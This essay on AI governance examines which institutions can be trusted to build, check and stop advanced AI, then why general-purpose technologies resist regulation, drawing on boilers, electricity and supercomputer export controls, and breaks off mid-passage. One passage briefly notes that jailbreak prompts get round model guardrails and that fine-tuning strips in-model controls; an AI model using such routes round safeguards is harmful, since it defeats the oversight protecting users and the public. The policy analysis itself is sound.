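# Who can be trusted with advanced AI, and why general-purpose technologies are hard to govern

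## What would make an institution trustworthy with advanced AI?

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do a wide range of tasks and are at least as capable as the best in use today. It is plausibly a general-purpose technology, which is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions where it is used. Its governance is the set of laws, policies, norms and organisations through which people try to steer how others build and use it.

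Much of governing advanced AI consists of a few decisions about each powerful model: whether to begin training it (the long, expensive computation that produces its abilities), whether to release it and to whom, and whether to halt it if it proves dangerous. Where no law or agreement gives these decisions to someone else, whoever owns the computers makes them.

Other bodies could make these decisions instead. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists AI companies and their hardware suppliers, states, standard-setting organisations, international organisations, and the public, including the media and civil society. Only some of these could plausibly make the final decision about a model, mainly frontier developers (the organisations that train the most capable models), national governments, and an international institution that states would set up together. A society might also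 divide the decision among many decision-makers, or decide that nobody should build such models, though somebody would have to enforce the ban.

### Building, checking and stopping

"Control" of advanced AI covers several powers that can be held separately. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Building takes money, chips and engineers. Checking means examining a model and the decisions around it, with enough access to find what the builder missed or would rather not report. The authority to stop is the power to halt a training run or a deployment, not just advise against it.

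In their account, different groups hold the powers to build, check and stop AI systems, and no structure connects them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can inspect the systems and issue warnings, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Each power is weak alone, because an evaluator who cannot stop a system can only publish a warning, and an official who can stop it but has no access to the tests cannot know when to do so. But a builder that also does the checking and stopping is judging its own work.

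Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as existing only where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while intervention can still change the outcome, and where those people are held accountable for failing to do so. Timing matters a great deal. Once a developer has published a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, for example, it cannot recall the copies, so the authority to stop a release is of very little use if nobody can exercise it until the following week.

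### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or body that someone might trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* draws this distinction and adds that trusting involves relying on others to be both competent and willing to do something, while remaining open to betrayal if they fail. Trust in this sense usually has three parts, as in "A trusts B to do X", and leaving out the X causes a lot of confusion. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of a schoolteacher whom one might trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Likewise, a person could trust a company to build a model but not to judge whether the model is safe to release.

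O'Neill argues that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which means asking who is trustworthy before asking who is trusted. Public discussion often treats a shortage of trust as the problem, but O'Neill calls more trust a "stupid aim", since people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of it. Opinion surveys measure only who is trusted. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture by O'Neill, cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Those figures don't help a patient decide whether a particular doctor is any good. Evidence about trustworthiness is much harder to get, O'Neill argues, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, since a false promise fails at once if everyone can see through it.

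The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, where the trusted party really is trustworthy. A society could therefore weigh all the evidence it had about a developer or a ministry, reasonably decide to trust it, and still be mistaken.

Self-interest could make another party willing and keep it willing, according to the political scientist Russell Hardin. He described trust as "encapsulated interest" in a 2002 definition reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. A trusts B when A believes that B wants their relationship to continue, and so has its own reasons to take A's interests into account. B doesn't need to feel goodwill toward A. For example, a fishmonger who wants customers back next week has a reason not to sell them bad fish.

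On Hardin's account, whether an institution can be trusted with advanced AI depends partly on whether it needs the people its decisions affect, and whether it will go on needing them. Companies need customers and workers, and elected governments need voters, taxpayers and soldiers. But an institution would need these people less if its AI systems could do much of the work it now depends on them for. On Hardin's account, there would then be less reason to trust it, even if the people inside it were no worse than before.

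Hardin's account also faces a well-known objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only to keep them around as objects of his sexual daydreams. He is trustworthy on Hardin's definition, because he wants the relationship to last and looks after most of their interests, but the women would surely disagree if they knew his motive. The case shows that someone can keep a relationship going while neglecting any of the other person's interests, as long as the other person cannot see the neglect. This is a problem for AI, because outsiders see little of what happens inside a developer or a security agency.

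Hardin concluded that most citizens know too little about officials' interests to form the beliefs that trust requires, so for them trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible". *Finding Trust in Government* (Faulkner, 2018) quotes this conclusion and rejects it. It separates predictive trust, which is a belief that someone will do what one relies on them to do, from affective trust, which includes an expectation that they ought to do it and will treat one's reliance as a reason to. Citizens can expect this of officials without calculating anyone's interests. This seems right about what trust is, but it helps less with the practical problem, because officials can still disappoint a proper expectation. With a powerful model, it matters a great deal whether citizens can predict what officials will do.

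### Competence, aims and constraints

*Federalist No. 57*, by Alexander Hamilton or James Madison, argues that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. We can judge any institution that might hold power over advanced AI by its wisdom, its virtue and the precautions that keep it virtuous.

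Competence is the ability to do a particular job, and skill at one job is weak evidence of skill at another. A builder needs to know what its model can do, a checker needs to recognise a dangerous result, and whoever has the authority to call a stop needs to understand a warning in time to act on it.

An institution's aims are what it is trying to bring about, and for whom. Honesty is part of this, because an institution that misreports its aims is hiding at least one of them.

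Constraints are whatever would keep the institution to its original aims if it came to want something else, or if those aims became harder to pursue. Examples include a law, a contract, a rival branch of government, an outsider with a veto, and the prospect of losing office. The test of a constraint is whether it would still hold when incentives change, because one that works only while nobody wants to break it doesn't restrain the institution.

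O'Neill uses a slightly different list, competence, honesty and reliability, and describes friends who are competent and honest but too forgetful to post a letter. A friend's reliability depends mostly on character, but an institution's reliability over ten years depends much more on constraints. Over that time, it replaces its leaders, takes on new owners and loses the staff who remember why a rule exists.

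An institution can pass two of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a developer has excellent engineers and founders who sincerely want to avoid harm. Its written policy requires a six-week safety review before a model is released, but its board can waive the policy by a simple majority. In the second week, a rival releases a similar model, the developer's largest customer threatens to leave, and the board waives the remaining four weeks. The developer passes on competence and arguably on aims, but it fails on constraints, because only the board's own willingness kept the policy in place. If the waiver had also required the signature of an outsider with no stake in keeping that customer, the review might have been completed.

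A society deciding who may train a powerful model mostly needs to know whether its reliance on an institution is justified, and constraints can help to justify it. One could object that constraints have nothing to do with trustworthiness, which is fair as a point about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain point, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person. Relying on a fully constrained institution would be like relying on an alarm clock.

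Accountability mechanisms do have drawbacks. O'Neill recalls a midwife who said that the paperwork for a birth took longer than delivering the baby. Faulkner adds that mechanisms meant to make people more predictable can undermine affective trust. A safety team that spends its days filling in forms for outsiders has less time to find faults, and may come to see the paperwork as its main job.

It can sometimes make sense to trust first and ask for proof later. Parents lend a teenager the car while half expecting some misuse, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and one might want to extend it to a young company or a new agency. Parents can usually take the risk because the likely harm is a dented car. But after a decision that nobody can reverse, there may be no later chance to benefit from the institution becoming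 more responsible.

### Delegation, promises and capture

Most people affected by advanced AI will depend on someone else to act for them. This creates a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), knows things the principal cannot easily observe, and has interests that may differ from the principal's. A car owner has this problem with a mechanic. With AI, the relationships are nested. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a society that relies on governments, governments that rely on laboratories, boards that rely on executives, and users who rely on developers, and at every link the better-informed party may also have the stronger incentive to proceed. A citizen who wants a dangerous model withdrawn might depend on a legislator, who depends on an agency, which depends on tests that the developer's own employees ran.

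The commitment problem can arise even when nobody hides anything, because a promise made sincerely now may not be in the promiser's interest to keep later. Roughly, self-interest sustains a promise only as long as the promiser would lose more than they gained by breaking it, and both the loss and the gain can change. When a developer promises to pause training at the first sign of some dangerous ability, the gain from breaking the promise is remote. By the time the sign appears, the developer may have spent the money and nearly finished the model, with a competitor close behind. Other parties can foresee this and discount the promise from the start, even if the developer is honest, because a dishonest developer could make the same promise.

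The usual solution is to give something up in advance. O'Neill trusts a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers. A frontier developer might do the equivalent by contractually giving stop authority to someone its chief executive cannot dismiss, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. A stop that management could revoke would not solve the problem. Governments face a harder version of this problem, since a legislature can usually repeal a law it passed to bind itself, and a state may be able to withdraw from a treaty.

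Giving an outsider control over a constraint shifts some of the trust to that outsider, who is also an agent. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because a supervisor may need the company for information, access and expertise, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the supervisor is doing a good job. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how a formally independent team inside a laboratory could be captured because the laboratory decides who works on it and can end the contract. The team might keep formal authority to order a stop, but with triggers so narrow that none ever applies. They would ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also concede that there is no final answer to who guards the guardians, since each new overseer needs overseeing.

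### The right to decide

An institution could be competent, have good aims and be properly constrained, yet still lack legitimacy, the right to decide for others. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it does. This distinction resembles the one between trustworthiness and trust, and here too a survey can measure only what people believe.

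Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution gives people reasons to follow its rules whether or not they like each one. A club member who agreed to follow the rules, for example, has a reason to follow even the silly ones. This matters for advanced AI because people will keep disagreeing about which models are too dangerous to release. If each party obeyed only the decisions it thought correct, no decision would settle these disagreements. Buchanan and Keohane don't require a legitimate institution to be fully just, because people who disagree about what justice requires can still support the same institution, and because progress towards justice needs institutions that work.

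Being effective does not give an institution this right. Suppose a company tested its models better than any government could, and its choices about release kept turning out well. The people who bore the risk would still never have given it the power to decide, and they might have no way to appeal its decisions or take that power back. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. His *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority. As the essay in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The essay argues that some reasonable citizens could doubt the experts' claim to know best, and that one cannot expect those citizens to accept it as a reason to obey.

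Peter does not accept so sharp a separation, and argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a ground of legitimate political authority. But Peter also holds that mutual accountability still matters, because many political questions are so complex that nobody has expertise solid enough to settle them. Decisions about the most capable AI models look like a clear example. If so, the two philosophers disagree less about this case than about the principle, and a developer that claimed authority based on its technical knowledge would have trouble justifying that claim to either of them.

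An institution can also have the right to decide but lack the competence. An elected legislature, for example, may have the right to decide when a model goes on sale but employ no one who can interpret the test results. Buchanan and Keohane hold that people should generally reform a legitimate but flawed institution rather than reject it outright. Running better tests would not give a company the right to decide, but a legislature can at least become more competent by hiring people and giving them access.

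## Why are general-purpose technologies hard to govern?

A legislature with good technical advice would still have to decide what its rules should apply to. This is fairly easy for a toaster, because it does one thing and can go wrong in only a few ways, but much harder for electricity, because it runs toasters, hospital ventilators and electric fences.

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) defined general-purpose technologies by three traits: wide use, continuing improvement and further invention by users. Such a technology spreads widely because it performs a generic function that many industries need. Steam engines and later electric motors supplied continuous rotary motion, and semiconductors supply binary logic. Each advance in the technology makes it more worthwhile for users to invent things of their own, and their inventions make it more worthwhile to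 improve the technology, which the two economists call innovational complementarity.

Electric motors had all three marks. They provided less than 5% of the horsepower installed in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930, while electric power became steadily cheaper. In a steam-powered factory, belts and shafts carried power from the engine, so machines had to stand close to it. Small electric motors let factory owners put each machine wherever the work flowed best, and much of the gain in productivity came from these new layouts.

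### One input, many uses

Dual use means that the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, though writers on security often mean only that a technology has both civilian and military applications. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) points out that every general-purpose technology is dual-use in this narrower sense, but not every dual-use technology is general-purpose. Aircraft engines have civilian and military applications, but few kinds of either. Nuclear fission had one main military application, the nuclear weapon. Armed forces use computers for targeting, logistics, decryption and much else, so a regulator could not list all the dangerous uses of a computer.

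The harm a technology does often depends almost entirely on how people use it. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen knife, which can dice a tomato, open a parcel or injure someone. Inspecting the knife doesn't show which of these will happen. Many countries restrict a few types of knife, such as switchblades, but most of the rules apply to particular settings. Airports keep knives out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count their surgical instruments so that none stays inside a patient, and youth camps set age limits.

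A general-purpose AI model needs different rules for different uses, because the harms have little in common. The same model might discriminate when screening job applicants, invent a case or expose a client's secrets when drafting legal documents, and produce something unsuitable for children when writing children's stories. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rule covering all of a model's applications has to leave out the details that made each one worrying. That leaves technical properties such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm.

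Different agencies usually oversee these settings, and each sees only its own part. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* observes that governments could once regulate a technology's effects through a single purpose-built agency, whereas oversight of AI will have to run through all the activities of government. Dividing oversight among agencies has an advantage, since a medical regulator knows medicine. But a fault in one widely used model could appear as three odd cases at the medical regulator, two at the employment regulator and one at a bar association, and all three bodies might miss the pattern.

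A government could avoid the problem by restricting the technology itself, but that would limit every user because of the harm a few of them do. The loss would include whatever users would have invented with the technology, which nobody can count. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that ordinary markets already produce "too little, too late" innovation in general-purpose technologies and their applications, because inventors on each side do not capture the benefits they create for the other. A broad restriction would make that shortfall worse. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model mathematically how industries adopt a risky new technology. They find that applying the same rule to every sector helps, but generally does not produce the best outcome.

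### Rules that go out of date

When a technology keeps improving, the rules for it can end up describing machines that hardly anyone uses. In 1865 Britain's Parliament required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicle to four miles per hour, or two in towns. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, recounts that lawmakers were thinking of steam traction engines, which had already killed people and sometimes weighed twelve to fourteen tons. Railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade, which stood to lose from the new vehicles, also lobbied for strict limits. By the 1890s the same rules applied to motor cars that weighed about a ton. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1896 and raised the limit to fourteen miles per hour, and commentators have since argued that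 Britain lost its early lead in making cars because of the delay.

Falling costs also increase the number of people a rule has to cover. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent by the early 1990s, so computers, which only governments and large firms could once afford, ended up in people's homes.

Software is even cheaper to spread, because a copy costs almost nothing. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk to a hackers' conference, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow describes how software publishers tried to stop copying. They put deliberate defects on their floppy disks, and the program checked for them. Skilled programmers removed the checks, and once computer networks spread, they could share their work as small files that anyone could use. The protection therefore had to defeat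 the best programmer who tried to remove it, not just the average customer.

The trained parameters of an AI model are stored as a file. A developer may spend tens of millions of dollars producing them, but if it releases the model as open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and each further copy costs about as much as the download. Boilers were different because somebody had to build each one, and an inspector could go and look at it.

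### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until a technology's effects are clear may help avoid bad rules, but it also makes the technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. Early on, when people could still change a technology's course, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). By then firms have invested in the technology, workers have trained for it, and people have arranged their lives around it.

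The dilemma is worse for general-purpose technologies because users invent so many of the applications. Early on, the effects are hard to foresee because they depend on applications that nobody has invented yet. Once users have built on the technology, changing it disrupts what they have built.

Ding and Dafoe's history of military electricity shows how badly informed an early regulator could have been. In the 1880s and 1890s, experts and journalists expected electric weapons that would deliver shocks across the battlefield, or "electric rays of destruction", but these never arrived. Armed forces instead got searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and wireless telegraphy, and in the First World War British radio intelligence tracked German communications at sea. A treaty based on the best forecasts of 1890 might well have banned electric rays without covering radio.

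*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article by the legal scholar Edward Parson, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. New technologies can have familiar risks. A new engine, for example, may emit pollutants that regulators already know how to measure. Regulators have struggled more when nobody had known how a technology could cause harm, as when chemists found in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. They have also struggled when the harm depended mostly on how people responded to a technology, or when the technology was too loosely defined for anyone to say what it included.

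Parson lists AI among the loosely defined technologies, which seems right for AI as a whole but too pessimistic about some of its uses. For example, a hiring model that discriminates may be new technology, but courts have dealt with employment discrimination for decades.

Collingridge's remedies were meant to keep mistakes correctable, for example by keeping several technical options open so that a society does not depend on any one of them. Economists have since reached similar conclusions. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that can learn about a technology's risks as it goes should adopt it gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can be released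 immediately or needs a restricted trial. If there is a trial, the regulator would then release or withdraw the system based on the results.

Trials, withdrawal and gradual adoption would all help, but a trial reveals only the uses its participants think of, and users of a general-purpose technology keep finding new ones after the trial ends. Withdrawing the technology works only while its developer controls every copy. Gradual adoption requires someone with the power to slow down everyone who would rather not wait.

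### The computer that runs every program but one

Doctorow also argues that a rule of thumb that serves lawmakers well elsewhere fails for computers. The rule is that lawmakers can usually remove a feature from a complicated, specialised machine without ruining it, but have to leave simple, general things alone. They can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but nobody asks Parliament to regulate wheels, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. A computer looks like a complicated, specialised machine, so a law against some type of program seems as feasible as a law against car phones.

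But a program is a list of elementary instructions, not a part of the computer that can be removed. A machine that can carry out those instructions for a spreadsheet can carry them out in another order for a program that copies films. Doctorow concludes that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones that somebody fears, dislikes or has outlawed. The closest approximation is "a computer with spyware", a fully capable machine with extra software that monitors the user and shuts down forbidden programs. Sony, for example, put hidden software on six million audio CDs to stop people from reading the sound files. Doctorow predicts that every attempt to control computers this way will end in surveillance and fail to stop what it was meant to prevent.

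An imperfect lock can still be useful when the aim is to make misuse less common. Most people, for example, never tamper with their games consoles. But such a lock is less useful when one skilled person can break it and pass the result to everybody else, or when a single misuse would be a disaster.

AI models differ from Doctorow's computers. A processor carries out instructions regardless of their purpose, but a language model's output depends on what a request means, so a developer can train it to explain chemistry and to refuse to help make a nerve agent. To that extent, developers can build a general-purpose system that does everything except the unwanted things, but they can't do it reliably. Coglianese and Crum note that users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model, getting round its guardrails with a few cleverly worded prompts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways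 to govern AI models while people are using them, adds that fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can remove the controls inside a model. Anyone who has the model's parameters and some computing power can do this.

Even a model that interpreted every request perfectly could not always tell which ones would lead to harm, because that often depends on who is asking and what they do next. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can ask how a lock works in the same words.

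The controls that survive fine-tuning run outside the model, on the computers of the company that hosts it. The company can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns in their requests and close their accounts. Ansari finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rest on technology already in commercial use, though none is adequate against a capable state that runs its own copy of the model. Monitoring individual requests also affects users' privacy. Doctorow's argument therefore holds for AI in a weaker form. A company can restrict a model on its own computers quite a lot, partly by watching its users, but it has little control over an open-weight model after release.

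### Inputs, models and uses

A government can regulate what goes into an AI model, the finished model, or each use of it. Suppose a developer trains a model that can find security flaws in a program's code. A hospital could use it to find and repair flaws in its patient records system, and a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws and break in.

The usual rule on inputs is a compute threshold, which applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a since-revoked United States executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends using computing power as a stand-in for capability because it lets officials examine the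 largest models early and leave low-risk training runs alone. Advanced chips are also scarce, which makes them easier to control than ideas, though AI has no ingredient as distinctive as the fissile material in a nuclear weapon.

A threshold based on training compute might well catch the flaw-finding model before anyone knew what it could do, but it would become less accurate each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months, so a threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. Regulators also rely on developers to report how much computing power they use.

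Dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold. Ansari explains that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. A gang that needs to find only one flaw might let a small model try a thousand times. Adding a cost test can worsen the problem. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that training a model of that size would cost about $155 million in 2024 but $31 million by 2029, so the bill would have gradually stopped applying to the models it was written for.

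A rule on the model itself could require the developer to test how well the model finds flaws, however much computing power went into it. Some safeguards clearly belong at this level. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which its developer can do more reliably than dozens of firms building products on top of it. A high score for finding flaws is harder to act on, because the hospital wants that ability too. If the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, the hospital loses a useful tool, while the gang may find a jailbreak or another model. The developer could instead give the full ability only to customers it has verified as defenders, perhaps with a few months' head start. That requires the developer to keep the model on its own computers and somebody to decide who counts as a defender.

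Wang and colleagues call rules on general-purpose models "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and recommend regulating uses and their effects instead. They also doubt tests of these models, because a model's score on standard problems may be a poor guide to its performance in real work. Their criticism seems right for most everyday harms but is less convincing for the ability to find software flaws, which is dangerous almost anywhere people depend on software and which a test can measure fairly directly.

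Rules on use would leave the hospital free to use the model, and might even require the hospital to repair flaws by a deadline. The gang would be breaking laws against computer intrusion, whatever tool it used. But its members may be anonymous and living abroad, and a prosecution would come after the hospital had lost its records. Parson notes that controlling a technology's users instead of the technology itself makes monitoring and enforcement harder, and is more likely to interfere with people's liberties. Rules on use work best when the authorities can find most offenders and society can bear the harm done in the meantime.

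These approaches can compensate for one another's weaknesses. A threshold could determine which models must be tested, with some provision for smaller models that perform equally well. The test results could determine who gets access first, and criminal law would apply to anyone who still misused the model. The EU's AI Act already divides duties among companies that provide a general-purpose model, those that build a system with it and those that use the system. Coglianese and Crum would add management-based regulation, which requires a firm to identify and manage the risks of its own products, because officials could not write a detailed rule for every use. This is sensible, but it again leaves firms checking their own work.

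### How electricity and engines came under control

Electricity and engines were general-purpose technologies, and most people now live with them quite safely. Law professor Noah Feldman, quoted in Fortune (2024), called electricity "probably the most regulated industry in U.S. history" and said it is still innovative. CEPA, a think tank, points to railways, where regulators addressed specific problems such as safety instead of passing broad controls, and their rules stayed relevant when diesel and electric trains replaced steam.

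These successes show that general-purpose technologies can be governed, but they depended on conditions that AI may not share.

One condition was that engineers could understand and inspect the danger. A weak boiler bursts under pressure, so an inspector can fill it with water, raise the pressure and see whether it holds. Bad wiring starts fires, which cost insurers money. In 1895 American fire insurers set up an electrical testing bureau, which PASS National identifies as the origin of Underwriters Laboratories, the safety-testing company whose mark still appears on appliances. Insurers and courts can push for safety in this way only when it is reasonably clear who must pay for an accident. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* warns that harms from AI will face the same unresolved liability gaps as harms from earlier software.

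Electrical standards also deal mostly with accidents. A fuse prevents a fire, but it does not stop a burglar from using an electric drill. Societies rely on the police to deal with burglars, which works well enough because a drill does not let one person rob a thousand houses in a night. A model that finds software flaws might let one person break into many computer systems in the same time.

Regulators also had plenty of time to respond to electricity. Ding and Dafoe report that electrification in the United States did not take off until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Large language models already had hundreds of millions of weekly users when Coglianese and Crum wrote in January 2025, about two years after the release of ChatGPT. Even with such widespread use, reorganising a factory or a hospital around these models may still take decades, but people can misuse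 them before then.

The United States took 33 years to learn to regulate steamboats, even though it had time and the danger could be inspected, and many people died in those years. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded and left about 150 people dead or missing. The law required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word. It also left local judges to find inspectors who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in making them, and few such people existed. In 1852 Congress specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required licences for pilots and engineers, but it did not ban racing. In 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded on the Mississippi and killed over 1,700 of them. Congress did not create a central inspection service until 1871, when it also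 let inspectors limit how many passengers a boat carried.

Each law corrected faults that wrecks had exposed in the one before, and Congress could keep learning this way because no wreck destroyed the rest of the fleet. Parson argues that environmental regulation, which has tended to lag behind the damage and then catch up, similarly works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Much of the harm from AI, including biased hiring and badly drafted contracts, probably meets this condition, and regulators can approach it much as they approached boilers and wiring. Rules for irreversible harms would have to be adequate the first time.

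## What does the governance of computers show?

Computers are probably the closest precedent for AI, and AI runs on them. Governments applied competition law to computer makers, wrote rules for particular uses, and restricted exports of the most powerful machines, but no country set up a single regulator for computers.

### Rules for companies and uses

In 1949 the US Justice Department sued AT&T, which dominated American telephone service. AT&T's Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept its equipment-making subsidiary but had to stay in regulated communications, so it could not enter the computer business. It also had to license its existing patents to other companies, mostly without royalties. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*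 that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, except in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market.

The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising general-purpose computers. The trial did not begin until 1975, and in 1982 the government dropped the case as without merit. By then people were buying personal computers, and the market described in the lawsuit had largely disappeared. In 1969 IBM also began to price software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies room to grow. The lawsuit may have contributed to that change, though people disagree about how much.

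Neither case settled what people could do with a computer. Legislatures regulated those uses one at a time. Sweden came closest to licensing computing itself, with a 1973 law that required a permit for each computerised register of personal data. The United States passed separate privacy laws for credit records, federal agencies' files and medical records, and made breaking into computers a crime. Aviation regulators check software in airliners, and medical regulators check software in pacemakers.

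Most other software needed nobody's permission. The two programmers who wrote the first popular spreadsheet in 1979 did not have to show a regulator that it was safe, and accountants found uses for it that no regulator would have listed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the digital economy made up about a tenth of American output in 2022. Light regulation and public money both deserve some of the credit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, recounts that the US armed forces and other federal agencies paid for much of the early research, including the network that became the Internet.

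Some of the harm from flawed software has fallen on people who had little say over it. Software licences usually disclaim liability for faults, so a company can sell a flawed program and leave its customers, or its customers' customers, to deal with the damage. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers in British hospitals, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 patients' appointments. The attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's software and a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it.

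In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) suggests that a governance model like the Internet's may suit AI that poses minimal risks. This seems right for a program that drafts emails, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model might also be used in a hospital.

### A limit that doubled every year

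Governments were much stricter about supercomputers, which can help to design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and required a licence to export one. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how that threshold changed. From 1996 the rules varied by country, and the later figures below are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

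| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Without the increases, the rule would have covered nearly everyone's computer. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

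Officials set the limit mainly by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how they chose 28,000 MTOPS. Industry expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the government put the limit just above it. A law passed in 1997 also made the president justify each increase to Congress and then wait, at first for six months, before it took effect. An increase announced in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000, the same day the government announced the next one.

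An export limit that rises with the computers on the market does not necessarily reflect the danger. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a computer rated at 958 MTOPS, and physicists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Those tasks did not require more computing power as desktop computers improved. GAO noted that a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report justifying that limit mentioned 22 of them and did not explain how any would affect national security if other countries could run it. In *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO made similar complaints about later changes to the limit.

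Buyers could also get around the limit by joining computers together. By 1999 people had linked ordinary machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while each machine stayed well below the limit. GAO concluded that the controls were "ineffective". That may be a little harsh, because GAO also reported that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls probably still made computing slower and more laborious for a weapons laboratory, even if they could not stop it from getting the computing power.

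Checking where the machines went was difficult too. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Getting them moved to a commercial computing centre in the same town took two years of negotiation. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were so old that they no longer needed a licence.

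### A new way to count

By 2000 the unit of measurement, MTOPS, was also failing. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, adds that MTOPS counted simple operations that cheap processors did well. This could overstate their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two, while arguably understating that of specialised supercomputers.

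The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications of high-precision numbers. For a computer with *n* processors,

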